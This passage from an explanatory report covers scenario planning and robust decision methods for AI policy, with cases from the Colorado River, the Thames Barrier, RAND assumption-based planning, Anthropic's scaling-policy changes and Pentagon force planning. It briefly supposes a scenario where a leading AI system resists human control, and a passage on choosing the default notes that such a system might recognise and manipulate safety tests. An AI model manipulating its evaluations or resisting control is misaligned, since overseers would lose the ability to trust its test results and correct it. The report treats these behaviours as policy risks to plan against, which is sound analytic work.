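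This is still a pilot. The researchers did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule, though they consider the particular ranking tentative. The researchers suggest that if a full study confirms this result, a government could begin preparing before deciding how much risk to accept.

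Another reason for caution is that some of the rules' agreement is built in, since four of the five require the capability to at least partly help (*E* ≥ 2). The "decisive only" rule sets a higher bar and is the only one that reorders the list. Under it, mobilising institutions passes in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model passes in 32 per cent, the highest share. Coordination helps a little in almost every crisis but rarely ends one. Even with these ratings, a government choosing between a coordination office and a power to shut down models would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which rule it used.

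The pilot also raises the problem that CFG's scores don't resolve. In some scenarios where people lose control of AI, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a response missing even one of them would fail. A finance ministry that funded only the three highest-ranked capabilities might have gained almost nothing. All but one of the 13 generally needed advance preparation.

The team stopped at 13 for lack of time. Rating every cell with several raters would take thousands of judgements, and those about actions no state has attempted would be informed guesses. The researchers have tried using language models as additional raters, but say someone must first check those ratings against experts' judgement.

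### A worked example

The results of different decision rules can differ more than they did in the pilot. Suppose a government is considering three policies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and scores each from 0 to 10 in the five scenarios that the Government Office for Science published in 2026. The scores below are invented. Licensing would require a company to get a licence before training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. Transparency rules would require companies to publish their safety tests and report serious incidents. An international agreement would limit the computing power that anybody may use for training, with inspectors to verify compliance.

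| Option | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Average | Largest regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transparency | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5.2 | 7 | 2 |
| Compute limit | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4.8 | 4 | 3 |

Each score should have a reason. Licensing gets only 2 in Open Frontier because much of the harm comes from models that anyone can download, and a licence does not recall them. It gets 7 in Transformation Economy, where two companies control the technology and a regulator can watch both closely. Transparency costs little and is sufficient in Slow Burn, where AI is already tightly constrained. In Take-Off, where a leading system resists human control, an incident report would probably arrive too late. The compute limit is very valuable in Take-Off, but in most other scenarios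 it is expensive and does little good.

Transparency has the best average. Licensing has the smallest maximum regret, meaning that it never scores more than 3 points below the best option for the scenario. The compute limit has the best worst case. Three officials could therefore agree on all fifteen scores and still recommend three different policies.

The average treats the five scenarios as equally likely. Suppose instead that Take-Off has probability *p* and the other four share the rest equally. The expected scores are then:

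- transparency: 6 − 4*p*
- licensing: 4.75 + 1.25*p*
- compute limit: 3.75 + 5.25*p*

Transparency is best when *p* is below about 24 per cent, the compute limit is best above 25 per cent, and licensing is best only between the two. To choose licensing with more confidence, an official would have to think Transformation Economy much more likely than the other scenarios. If it has a 50 per cent chance, Take-Off 20 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, licensing scores 5.9, the compute limit 5.3 and transparency 4.8.

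The table therefore shows what someone must believe to choose each option. A minister who puts the probability of Take-Off at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 20 per cent can both vote for transparency without settling their disagreement. If the second minister puts it at 40 per cent, they do need to settle it, but they now know that they disagree about the odds of one scenario, not the merits of incident reports. They might also be able to improve the losing option before they choose, for instance by adding a trigger.

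### Letting a computer fill in the table

Robust decision making, a computer search for the ways a policy could fail, fills in the same kind of table with thousands of columns. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND book. They divide a problem into the available actions, the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect the other three. In the workshop table, the first three are the rows, the columns and the scores, and the fourth is the participants' beliefs about how the world works. A computer needs those relationships written down as a model. Lempert (2019) writes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the computing is meant to produce better decisions, not better predictions.

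The question of what one must believe comes from this method. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the method changed an argument about terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism. In 2002 Congress offered them a federal guarantee against very large losses if they resumed this cover. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that after a big attack Congress would pay nothing to owners without insurance.

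The RAND team let that payment vary from nothing to the whole loss, along with 16 other uncertain factors, and ran thousands of combinations. The payment and the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of damage mattered most. The guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both. At the usual estimate of the risk, it would cost them money only if Congress left uninsured owners with almost nothing. Congress renewed the guarantee. By the researchers' own account, their analysis played a significant part in the debate.

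A search can also find a combination of conditions that a workshop would miss. Lempert and colleagues describe a Californian water agency whose long-range plan took no account of climate change. In 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency expected. These failures happened only when rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, less of the rain soaked into the aquifers, and climate change cut imported water by more than expected. Any one of these conditions alone did little harm. Four scenarios written by hand could easily include all three without combining them. The agency changed its plan, and the number of high-cost futures fell to 25.

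### The Colorado River

The most prominent recent use concerns the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in the American West and Mexico. The main rules for sharing its water and running its two great reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire at the end of 2026. Federal officials had to compare new ones without knowing how dry the river would become. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) sets out how they did it. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty.)

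The bureau simulated each set of rules in 1,200 futures running to 2060, combining 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels. An option's robustness was the share of futures in which it met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. The dam cannot generate power below 3,490 feet. The bureau also worked with experts on fish, electricity, air quality and other subjects to run more than 100 analyses covering 17 resources.

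The share of simulated futures in which an option succeeds is not a probability, because including more dry sequences would have changed it for every option. The bureau therefore used the shares only to rank the options against each other, and looked separately for the conditions in which each would fail. A set of rules called Supply Driven was likely to let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year through a ten-year drought. The worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Anyone who expects the next few decades to be no wetter than the last should therefore expect those rules to fail. An official can use that threshold without choosing a climate model. The bureau used a program to find the flow that best separated success from failure, chosen so that about 90 per cent of the futures marked as safe were safe in the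 simulation.

The bureau also put a version of the tool online, so that states, tribes and cities could design their own rules and see in which conditions those rules failed. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies, some of which shaped the official options. The final study used the same method and ran each option through 400 flow sequences, according to RiverWare (2026), whose software runs the river model.

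The U.S. Department of the Interior announced the resulting ten-year framework on 21 August 2026 in *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*. It permits a broad range of operations but sets detailed rules for only the first two years. Both reservoirs had just hit record lows, and the seven states had failed to agree on who should take less water. Becker reported in *Federal Colorado River plan leaves states guessing every two years* that the federal government can impose cuts on California, Arizona and Nevada but has no comparable power over the four upstream states. If the deadlock continues, the government will issue new rules every two years.

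This is a robust option for the federal government, since it can adjust as the river changes, but it adds uncertainty for a city that needs decades to build a reservoir or a desalination plant. A manager at Southern California's main water supplier told Becker that the supplier can't plan for its future under the deal. An option can therefore be robust for the person filling in the table because somebody else carries the risk. The simulations could rank rules by how well they protected the river's users, but they could not give anyone the power to make the upstream states accept a cut.

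AI policy has no agreed model, so people will have to assign the scores. Planners can still look for the threshold at which their choice changes, as in the example of the two ministers.

### How the scores mislead

People tend to score their own ideas generously, and New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns officials about confirmation bias in this exercise. CFG had published a blueprint for a "CERN for AI", the public laboratory mentioned earlier, before seven of its staff rated the idea and it reached the final twenty. They may well have been right about it, and scoring independently kept them from copying one another, but they all worked for the organisation that had proposed it. An easy remedy is to have someone who opposes an option score it too, then discuss the cells where the two scores differ most.

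Another safeguard is to settle the scoring rules in advance. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) tested the published policies of five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios, and froze the documents, scenarios and rules the day before scoring began. But Poudyal did all the scoring alone, so the freeze kept the standards from shifting but did not protect against one person's misreadings.

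That study is more useful as a lesson about vague policies. Each of the 75 cases paired one university with one scenario. Poudyal checked whether the documents provided a route to an accountable decision, which required somebody with the authority to decide, criteria, a procedure, and protection for the people affected. Only 20 cases had such a route. These were 16 of the 25 cases where AI only assisted a person and four of the 25 where a person delegated a task to it. None of the 25 cases where the AI acted on its own had one. In 50 cases the university had named a responsible person or office, but only in general terms, without enough criteria or process for a decision. Poudyal did not average the parts, because a clear principle does not help a student if nobody has the authority to apply it.

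A workshop would probably have scored more generously. "The faculty will oversee the use of AI" sounds reasonable in any future because it commits no one to anything that could go wrong. DPMC therefore tells officials to develop their options far enough to test them. An official who proposes "more investment in AI safety" should have to name the budget, the institution and the first three things it would do. Otherwise the group will imagine a good version for each scenario and rate the option robust in all of them.

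The compute limit in the worked example has a subtler form of this fault. It scored 9 in Take-Off on the assumption that the treaty existed and inspectors could verify it. But the Government Office for Science gave Take-Off its lowest score for global cooperation. The workshop rule against changing a scenario to help a policy applies here, so the group should score the attempt to get a treaty. If the attempt has an even chance of success and would score 1 if it failed, the 9 becomes a 5. With the other four scenarios still equally likely, the limit then trails licensing by exactly one point, whatever the probability of Take-Off.

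Numbers also look more exact than the judgements behind them. Suppose one member of the group argues that licensing in Open Frontier deserves a 3, since a licence would at least slow down the strongest downloadable models. With that change, licensing still has the smallest maximum regret, the only measure it led before, and it now ties with transparency for the best average and with the compute limit for the best worst case. Nobody can tell a 2 from a 3 with much confidence, so a group should change each doubtful score by a point and see whether its choice changes. If it does, the group needs to discuss that score further.

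A weakness specific to the regret column is that a policy's regret depends on which other policies are in the table. For example, a scheme to protect hospitals and banks from cyberattack might score 8 in Open Frontier, 2 in Take-Off and 4 in the other scenarios. Nobody would choose it on its own, but adding it to the table raises the best score in Open Frontier from 5 to 8. The largest regret then rises from 3 to 6 for licensing and from 4 to 5 for the compute limit. The compute limit now has the lowest figure in the column, although neither policy has changed.

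A bigger problem with averages is that a point may not be worth the same in every scenario. The step from 5 to 7 in Slow Burn might mean less paperwork and a few prevented frauds, while the same step in Take-Off might decide whether people keep control of the most powerful systems in the world. If a point in Take-Off is worth over a third more than a point elsewhere, the compute limit has the best average at equal odds. Many people would say it is worth a hundred times more. A ten-point scale hides this difference, so the group should openly agree on what a point is worth in each scenario before anybody adds up an option's scores. Mengesha and colleagues avoid part of the problem by not adding scores, although they point out that counting scenarios equally is also a choice.

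Requiring an option to work everywhere can do the most damage. Suppose the government keeps only policies that score 5 or more in at least four of the five scenarios. Only transparency passes. The resulting plan is still called robust, even though it drops the only policy that does very well in Take-Off and keeps the one that does worst there.

CFG's study applied a similar test, admitting only options that would be valuable in several futures, and CFG concedes that it may have left out important measures that suit a single scenario. The test favours general strengths such as money, skilled staff and computing power, and half of the final twenty options are not specific to AI. None is a legal power to halt a dangerous training run, which would be useless in Plateau but possibly the most important thing a government could have in Take-off.

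Keeping a separate list of options that only the worst scenarios call for solves much of this. Mengesha and colleagues compared what a government would need in scenarios that threaten human survival with what it would need in a lesser global catastrophe. Of their 13 capabilities, the ones needed only in the worst scenarios all involved containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. That list is short enough for a government to estimate the cost of each item and decide whether to hold it as insurance. The government would never have considered these options if the first filter had removed them.

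## Repairing a policy that fails in some scenarios

In the invented scoring table, transparency rules did at least passably in every scenario except Take-Off, where they scored 2. Finding out why they fail there and fixing them may be easier for the government than choosing another policy. Such failures usually come from an assumption that holds in some scenarios but not in others.

RAND researchers developed a way to find such assumptions in the late 1980s, when the US Army was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends, which the collapse of the Soviet Union soon broke. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from an existing plan. Planners list the assumptions behind it, pick out those that matter most and could fail, choose signposts that would show them failing, and then decide what actions to take in advance.

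The researchers tried this on a draft of the Army's future doctrine. They read the documents, interviewed their writers, and agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of them unwritten. In the sample they published, only the unwritten ones were arguably load-bearing. One was that American long-range weapons would work. The doctrine depended on this but did not discuss what to do if an enemy found a way to stop them. The writers also assumed that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces. This mattered a great deal to the Army but was not load-bearing, because the Army's operations would be the same if it fought alone.

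An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers. To find such events, the team told 16 RAND analysts and Army officers to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and then had to guess the Army's purpose. Their questions, such as whether a rival superpower existed or whether the United Nations had become strong enough to keep the peace itself, showed what they thought could change. Matching the questions to the list of assumptions left four to plan around.

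A good signpost is clear and hard to fake. A rival learning to defeat long-range weapons would have to test new equipment and then issue it to troops, and the Army knew roughly how long that takes. It was much harder to find a signpost for the United Nations replacing America as the world's policeman, since no single peacekeeping mission would prove it.

Signposts can also be people. Shell was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if Western Europe kept limiting its purchases of Soviet gas. Its planners listed the Soviet politicians and economists who might lead a thaw. The list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow as his adviser in 1985. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, who had run Shell's scenario team and may have embellished it.

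### Shaping and hedging

Planners can try to stop an assumption from failing, which is called shaping, or prepare for its failure, which is called hedging. Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) gives the example of driving an unreliable car to a dinner date. Having the car repaired is shaping, while asking a neighbour beforehand whether you could borrow theirs is hedging. The Army could take a shaping action by funding research to keep its long-range weapons ahead of the defences against them.

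Planners cannot take every precaution at once, so Dewar and colleagues give a test for which to take now. Planners can wait if a signpost will give them enough warning to finish the action before the assumption breaks, or if, without warning, they could still act quickly enough after it breaks. Otherwise they should act at once. By this test, the town should build the wide foundations now, because the council cannot add them under a finished wall when the river starts to rise.

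The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar admits that it is difficult to count the surprises it has prevented, and offers two cases instead. In late 2000 a manufacturer learned that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, but the market fell before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. The Army changed its doctrine to stress keeping its lead in long-range weapons, and the lead then held, so the assumption was never tested. Both accounts come from Dewar, the method's chief developer. They do suggest a more modest benefit, which is that outsiders can find assumptions that planners have stopped noticing.

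### Licensing by computing power

The licensing policy in the worked example, which applies above a set amount of computing power, has at least three load-bearing assumptions.

| Assumption | Signpost that it is failing | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power means a more capable model | A model trained below the limit matches licensed models in tests | Few available | Let the regulator lower the limit, or add a test of ability, without a new law |
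| Companies will not move their training abroad | A licensed company plans its largest data centre in a country with looser rules | Agree on the same limit with allied countries | Require a licence to sell a model at home, wherever the company trained it |
| The regulator can tell whether a model is dangerous | Competent testers disagree about whether a model has passed a danger level | Pay for better tests and the staff to run them | Require safeguards whenever the result is unclear |

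The practice of Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, gives a reason to doubt the first assumption. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in 2024 to reassess its models after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. A legal limit based only on the computing power used in training would miss both kinds of progress.

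Suppose a new licensing law takes three years to pass and a cheaper way of training spreads through the industry in one. Governments would then have too little warning to pass a new law, so the first law has to include the power to change the limit. A company that wants to train abroad must build or rent a data centre there, which gives the regulator some notice. But negotiating a common limit with allies could easily take longer than building a data centre, so governments shouldn't wait for that signpost before they start negotiating.

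The third assumption already looks doubtful. Anthropic (2026), explaining its policy changes, reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing does not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with real people take so long that more powerful models are released before the results arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that AI systems often reach the top scores on leading tests within two years of a test's release. A regulator that begins work now should therefore start with the hedge. It also has to fix this assumption before it can monitor the first, because only testing can reveal that a model below the limit is as capable as a licensed one.

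These repairs don't change licensing's score of 2 in Open Frontier. Licensing fails there because of a fourth assumption, that the licence holder keeps control of the model. To repair this, the government would have to make the licence cover publication as well as training, and would lose some of the benefits of open models.

### Waiting for the Thames

London has a much larger counterpart to the town's expandable wall. In 2012 the Environment Agency published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan to protect the city and the estuary from the sea for the rest of the century. The plan uses adaptive pathways, meaning officials set out a sequence of actions, fix the measurements that will decide when each one is due, and leave some choices between routes until later.

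The Thames estuary has 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates. The largest decision concerns the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in east London that the Environment Agency closes when it expects the tide to top the walls upstream. The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the thresholds, and the Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the current deadlines. The water levels have a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring in any year and are measured from the national reference height.

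| Threshold | Work to finish before the river reaches it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Water level at Southend passes 5.24 metres | Raise the walls downstream of the barrier by 30 to 60 centimetres | 2040 |
| The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise some upstream walls by about 50 centimetres | 2050 |
| Water level at the barrier passes 6.5 metres | Upgrade or replace the barrier, and raise the downstream walls by another 1 to 1.5 metres | 2070 |

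The barrier is limited to 50 closures because engineers cannot maintain it properly if it closes too often, and it becomes less reliable. Higher walls upstream let the Agency admit higher tides and close the barrier less often. The heights in the plan stay fixed, and the deadlines move if the sea rises faster or slower than the Agency expects.

The barrier project takes thirty years and must be finished before the river reaches a threshold, so the Agency intends to choose among seven options by 2040. Four have very similar costs and benefits: upgrading the barrier, upgrading it later with the help of land set aside to store floodwater, and building a new barrier at either of two sites downstream. The other three add locks for ships and a second set of gates. The Agency cannot justify their cost at the sea-level rise it now projects, but it expects to need such a barrier by 2120 whatever it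 chooses in 2040.

Every five years, staff check indicators such as sea level, population and the condition of the walls, and every ten years they revise the plan, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. For the first full review, researchers digitised over a century of readings from fifteen tide-gauge sites. Sea level in the estuary rose by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021).

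The Agency then brought forward the deadline for the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the barrier decision from 2050 to 2040, although the barrier itself is still due in 2070. The Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* says this is to allow enough time for planning and approval. The Agency now also allows 10 to 15 years for planning the downstream walls, instead of five. The review therefore corrected the estimates of how long planning and approval take as well as how fast the sea rises, because a trigger set at the right water level would still have come too late if the lead time was too short.

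Keeping the options open is difficult along a crowded estuary, because the Agency needs rights to the land for every option until it picks one. It has marked out areas of 4 and 7 square kilometres in which a new barrier might go. Officials have revised their dates when the evidence changed, but the main upgrades come after 2035, so it isn't yet known whether a government will pay for a new barrier when the date arrives.

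### Adding a trigger to the transparency rules

Suppose the government does something similar with its transparency rules, so that stricter limits on training and use take effect if test results or incident reports show that a model has passed an agreed danger level. The scores, again invented, might then be 7, 5, 7, 5 and 6. The Take-Off score rises from 2 to 6, but not to the 9 of the international compute limit, because one country's limits come late and do not bind companies elsewhere. The average is 6.0, the highest of any option. The largest regret is 3, the same as for licensing, and the worst score is 5, compared with 3 or lower for every other option.

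That assumes the trigger works. If it fails, the government has only the plain transparency rules, which score 2. With a failure probability of *q*, the expected Take-Off score is therefore 6(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 6 − 4*q*.

| Chance that the trigger fails | Take-Off score | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6.0 | 3 |
| 25 per cent | 5 | 5.8 | 4 |
| 50 per cent | 4 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 100 per cent | 2 | 5.2 | 7 |

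The average changes little, because Take-Off is only one of five scenarios, but the largest regret more than doubles. The trigger works only if somebody detects the danger in time and somebody is then willing to act. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the trigger works 64 per cent of the time.

The minister who puts the probability of Take-Off at 40 per cent, and who therefore preferred the compute limit, might now prefer the transparency rules with a trigger. At that probability the limit is worth 5.85 and the rules are worth 6 − 1.6*q*, where *q* is the chance that the trigger fails. The rules are therefore better only if the trigger fails less than about 9 per cent of the time, which requires detection and willingness to act to each be about 95 per cent reliable. If the group lowers the compute limit's score because the treaty may never happen, licensing becomes the main rival, and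 the rules would still score higher even if the trigger failed nearly half the time. The ministers no longer have to agree on how likely Take-Off is, but they do have to agree on how reliable the regulator's detection is and how willing each of them would be to act on it.

### Triggers that already exist for AI

Developers of frontier AI have set their own triggers, called if-then commitments. If a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Laws in California, New York and the European Union build on these policies. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the thresholds differ substantially between companies and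 that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

Anthropic's trigger has worked at least in part. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The company says it applied the safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

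Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise any plan that assumes advanced AI is a long way off if AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. The first trigger is fairly easy to observe. The second depends on what "half" measures, since an AI might write nearly all of a laboratory's code while people still choose every experiment. AI companies are best placed to measure it, but the RAND researchers expect them to hesitate for fear of competitors and regulators. The researchers also warn that an annual check would be too slow if progress is fast. The Environment Agency can check every five years because the sea rises by millimetres a year and the owners of tide gauges don't lose money when readings are high.

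### A trigger under competition

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

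Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its other reasons are that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For the last of these, it cites a RAND finding that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

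The 2023 policy rested on what Dewar calls a load-bearing assumption. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became very dangerous, the world would see the danger and governments would help coordinate safeguards. When it judged that this was not happening, it changed the plan. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a trigger is meant to bind a company in this way, by settling what it will do before the pressure arrives.

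Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The second version of its policy already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that might mean very costly safeguards or a halt. They prefer an honest weaker commitment to a strong one that the company would not keep, and they note that the change did not weaken any safeguard already in place. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the new public risk reports that came with it.

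Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them. Because this second commitment depends on what every such competitor does, a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from it. If every company adopted the same rule, none would have to act first.

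The way the threshold is measured has also changed. In the February version, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records two further revisions. Under the latest, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives less reason to expect a sudden acceleration. That is reasonable, but it also means that a model could stay below the threshold even if AI were mainly responsible for keeping progress steady. In the same document, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but it sets no fixed level at which it would do so.

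### Choosing the default

A government does not face quite the same problem, because it can bind all the companies on its territory at once, but it does have rivals abroad. In Take-Off, ministers would be most afraid of falling behind, and the leading system might be able to recognise and manipulate the tests. Anthropic warns in its policy that future models may have this ability. The group should therefore estimate *q* specifically for Take-Off, since a regulator that catches 90 per cent of problems in ordinary years may do far worse in that scenario.

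One remedy is to reverse the default, so that the limits take effect automatically when a model reaches the danger level unless ministers vote to suspend them. This makes inaction less likely and false alarms more likely. Suppose that a false alarm has probability *f* in each of the other four scenarios and lowers the policy's score there to that of the compute limit. If all the scenarios are equally likely, the average becomes 6 − 0.8*q* − 1.8*f*. If the trigger fails half the time, adding it to the transparency rules is worthwhile only if *f* is below about 22 per cent.

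A trigger that requires ministers to decide to act might fail 50 per cent of the time and give false alarms 5 per cent of the time. One that imposes limits automatically might fail 20 per cent of the time and give false alarms 30 per cent of the time. If the probability of Take-Off is 20 per cent, the discretionary version scores 5.5 and the automatic one 5.3. At 40 per cent, the automatic version leads by 5.3 to 5.1, and the two score the same at about 32 per cent. The ministers who disagreed about Take-Off can agree to have a trigger, but they will probably disagree about whether it should need their approval.

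## How militaries test force plans and war plans

Armed forces use planning scenarios to test their plans for what to buy, because a new warship may take a decade to arrive and nobody knows whom it will have to fight. Once they have the ships, they play wargames to see how a plan for using them fares against an opponent who is trying to beat it.

### Two wars at once

In the early twentieth century, American planners prepared for wars with particular countries and gave each a colour, such as Orange for Japan and Red for Britain. During the Cold War they planned mostly against the Soviet Union. Its collapse left them with no obvious way to decide how large the armed forces should be. In the Bottom-Up Review of 1993, the Pentagon decided that the United States should be able to fight and win two major regional wars at the same time. The planners had in mind invasions by Iraq and North Korea.

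Planners call a rule like this a force planning construct, and it leads fairly directly to a budget. The review estimated that one regional war would take ten wings of fighter aircraft, and the Pentagon kept twenty. The main argument for the second ten was that an enemy might attack while American forces were busy elsewhere. Colonel Troxell, writing for the Army War College in 1997, defended the standard as logical for a country with worldwide interests. Conetta and Knight (1993), in *Rand's 'New Calculus' and the Impasse of US Defense Restructuring*, criticised the scenarios and simulations behind the standard, which they thought still followed the logic of the Cold War front in Europe.

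According to *Shaping America's Future Military* (Gunzinger, 2013), the scenarios also depended on planners' assumptions that American forces would have bases close to the enemy's border, little opposition in the air, safe waters near the coast and secure networks. Those conditions broadly held in the 1991 Gulf War, so forces built on these assumptions would be best suited to fighting a similar war.

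### How the services protect their programmes

In the 1990s each service also had its own assumptions and methods, which tended to favour the forces it already wanted. If the Navy asked for ships and the Air Force for fighters, the defence secretary had no common basis for choosing between them, according to officials quoted in *Defense Strategy* (2019), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office.

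In 2002 the Pentagon set up a shared process, later named Support for Strategic Analysis. Its policy office wrote a short scenario giving the threat, the American objectives and the main assumptions. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior military officer, added a plan of operations and the major units it would need. The Pentagon's cost and programme analysts then worked out which supporting units were needed and how many of each. The services put all this into their own models of the war and used the results to support their budget requests.

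Michael Fitzsimmons, who worked on the process as a Pentagon staff member and a consultant, explains its failures in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), a monograph for the U.S. Army War College. The managers insisted that the scenarios were only starting points, but too few people did the follow-up analysis, so the starting point often became the answer. The services therefore fought over details as small as how much parking space an ally would offer at a commercial airport. If the Army and the Marines both wanted a mission, the drafters might give some of it to each. If a swarm of drones looked like the best way to hit a target but official doctrine did not yet cover swarms, the drafters chose another method.

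Officials who ran the process told the auditors that the services deliberately used their part in the drafting to get their favoured forces into the starting point. A service could also use any number of units already in its plans. All four services tended to assume that their units would be ready for war, although they were reporting readiness problems that would take four years or more to fix. The existing force could hardly fail such a test, because the services had built the policy under test into the scenario.

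Service officials told GAO that they had few analysts and that salaries, contracts and other fixed costs left them little room to change their budgets. The Pentagon replied that the services routinely tested their assumptions for internal use, and that its process was sound but badly managed. But GAO heard that the services were reluctant to share their bolder analyses because they feared losing forces, so their internal work would not have helped a defence secretary choose between them.

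### Slow, detailed and unused

Building and approving the detailed figures for a single threat took one to two years. The law requires a new defence strategy at least every four years, so a team working on one threat at a time would finish two to four sets of figures before the strategy changed.

In 2005 the policy office shortened its scenarios because the detail encouraged false precision. It also removed the alternative settings for important variables, since hardly anyone used them. Some participants saw this as giving up, because varying the assumptions had been a main purpose of the process. The cost and programme office withdrew in 2011 and 2012. Its director, Christine Fox, wanted the staff for other work and worried that the models had become too complex for even the people who ran them to understand. The Joint Staff stopped contributing in 2015. By September 2018 the library had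 no detailed figures for any threat.

The process had its best chance in 2011, when President Obama told the Pentagon to find another $400 billion of savings over ten years. Planners had just finished three alternative futures for this kind of decision, each with a decade-long timeline of overlapping operations. Yet the Joint Staff and the cost and programme office, which had helped to run the process, chose to work from current war plans and operations instead. The defence secretary, Leon Panetta, issued planning guidance from which editors had removed every reference to the scenarios. In the autumn, senior leaders held a tabletop exercise using scenarios that their staff had pieced together from several sources.

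Fitzsimmons gives several reasons. Many commanders thought the official scenarios were unrealistic, and three sets of overlapping wars were too complicated for a meeting of two dozen people. A defence secretary also spends every day on current operations but sees the planning scenarios only a few times a year. His main explanation is that the Pentagon was using one product for two kinds of decision. Officials choosing between two missile designs need great detail and fairly stable assumptions, while officials choosing between a larger army and a larger navy need many rough scenarios that they are free to change. He recommends separating the two kinds of work. His account depends partly on his own experience and on interviews with unnamed officials, but the auditors' account of the delays and withdrawals agrees with it.

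Mazarr, Best and colleagues at RAND are less critical in *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* (2019). They think the process gives leaders a useful chance to test a proposed force, but that it reacts too slowly and settles on a single approved version of each war. They suggest that a small team constantly write rough scenarios, from which leaders would pick a few for full study. In an earlier RAND study for Congress, Paul Davis advised the Pentagon to replace the process with simpler analysis.

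Wars and budgets have changed the American armed forces more than scenarios have. *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (Cohen, 2018) studied a dozen reviews of American defence since the end of the Cold War and concluded that budget cuts drove their decisions more than events abroad did. Gunzinger reached a similar conclusion, as did the Pentagon's own leaders in a 2016 memorandum that GAO cites. Cohen adds that this may not be bad, because the reviews often missed major events only a few years away and large changes based on them could have been serious mistakes.

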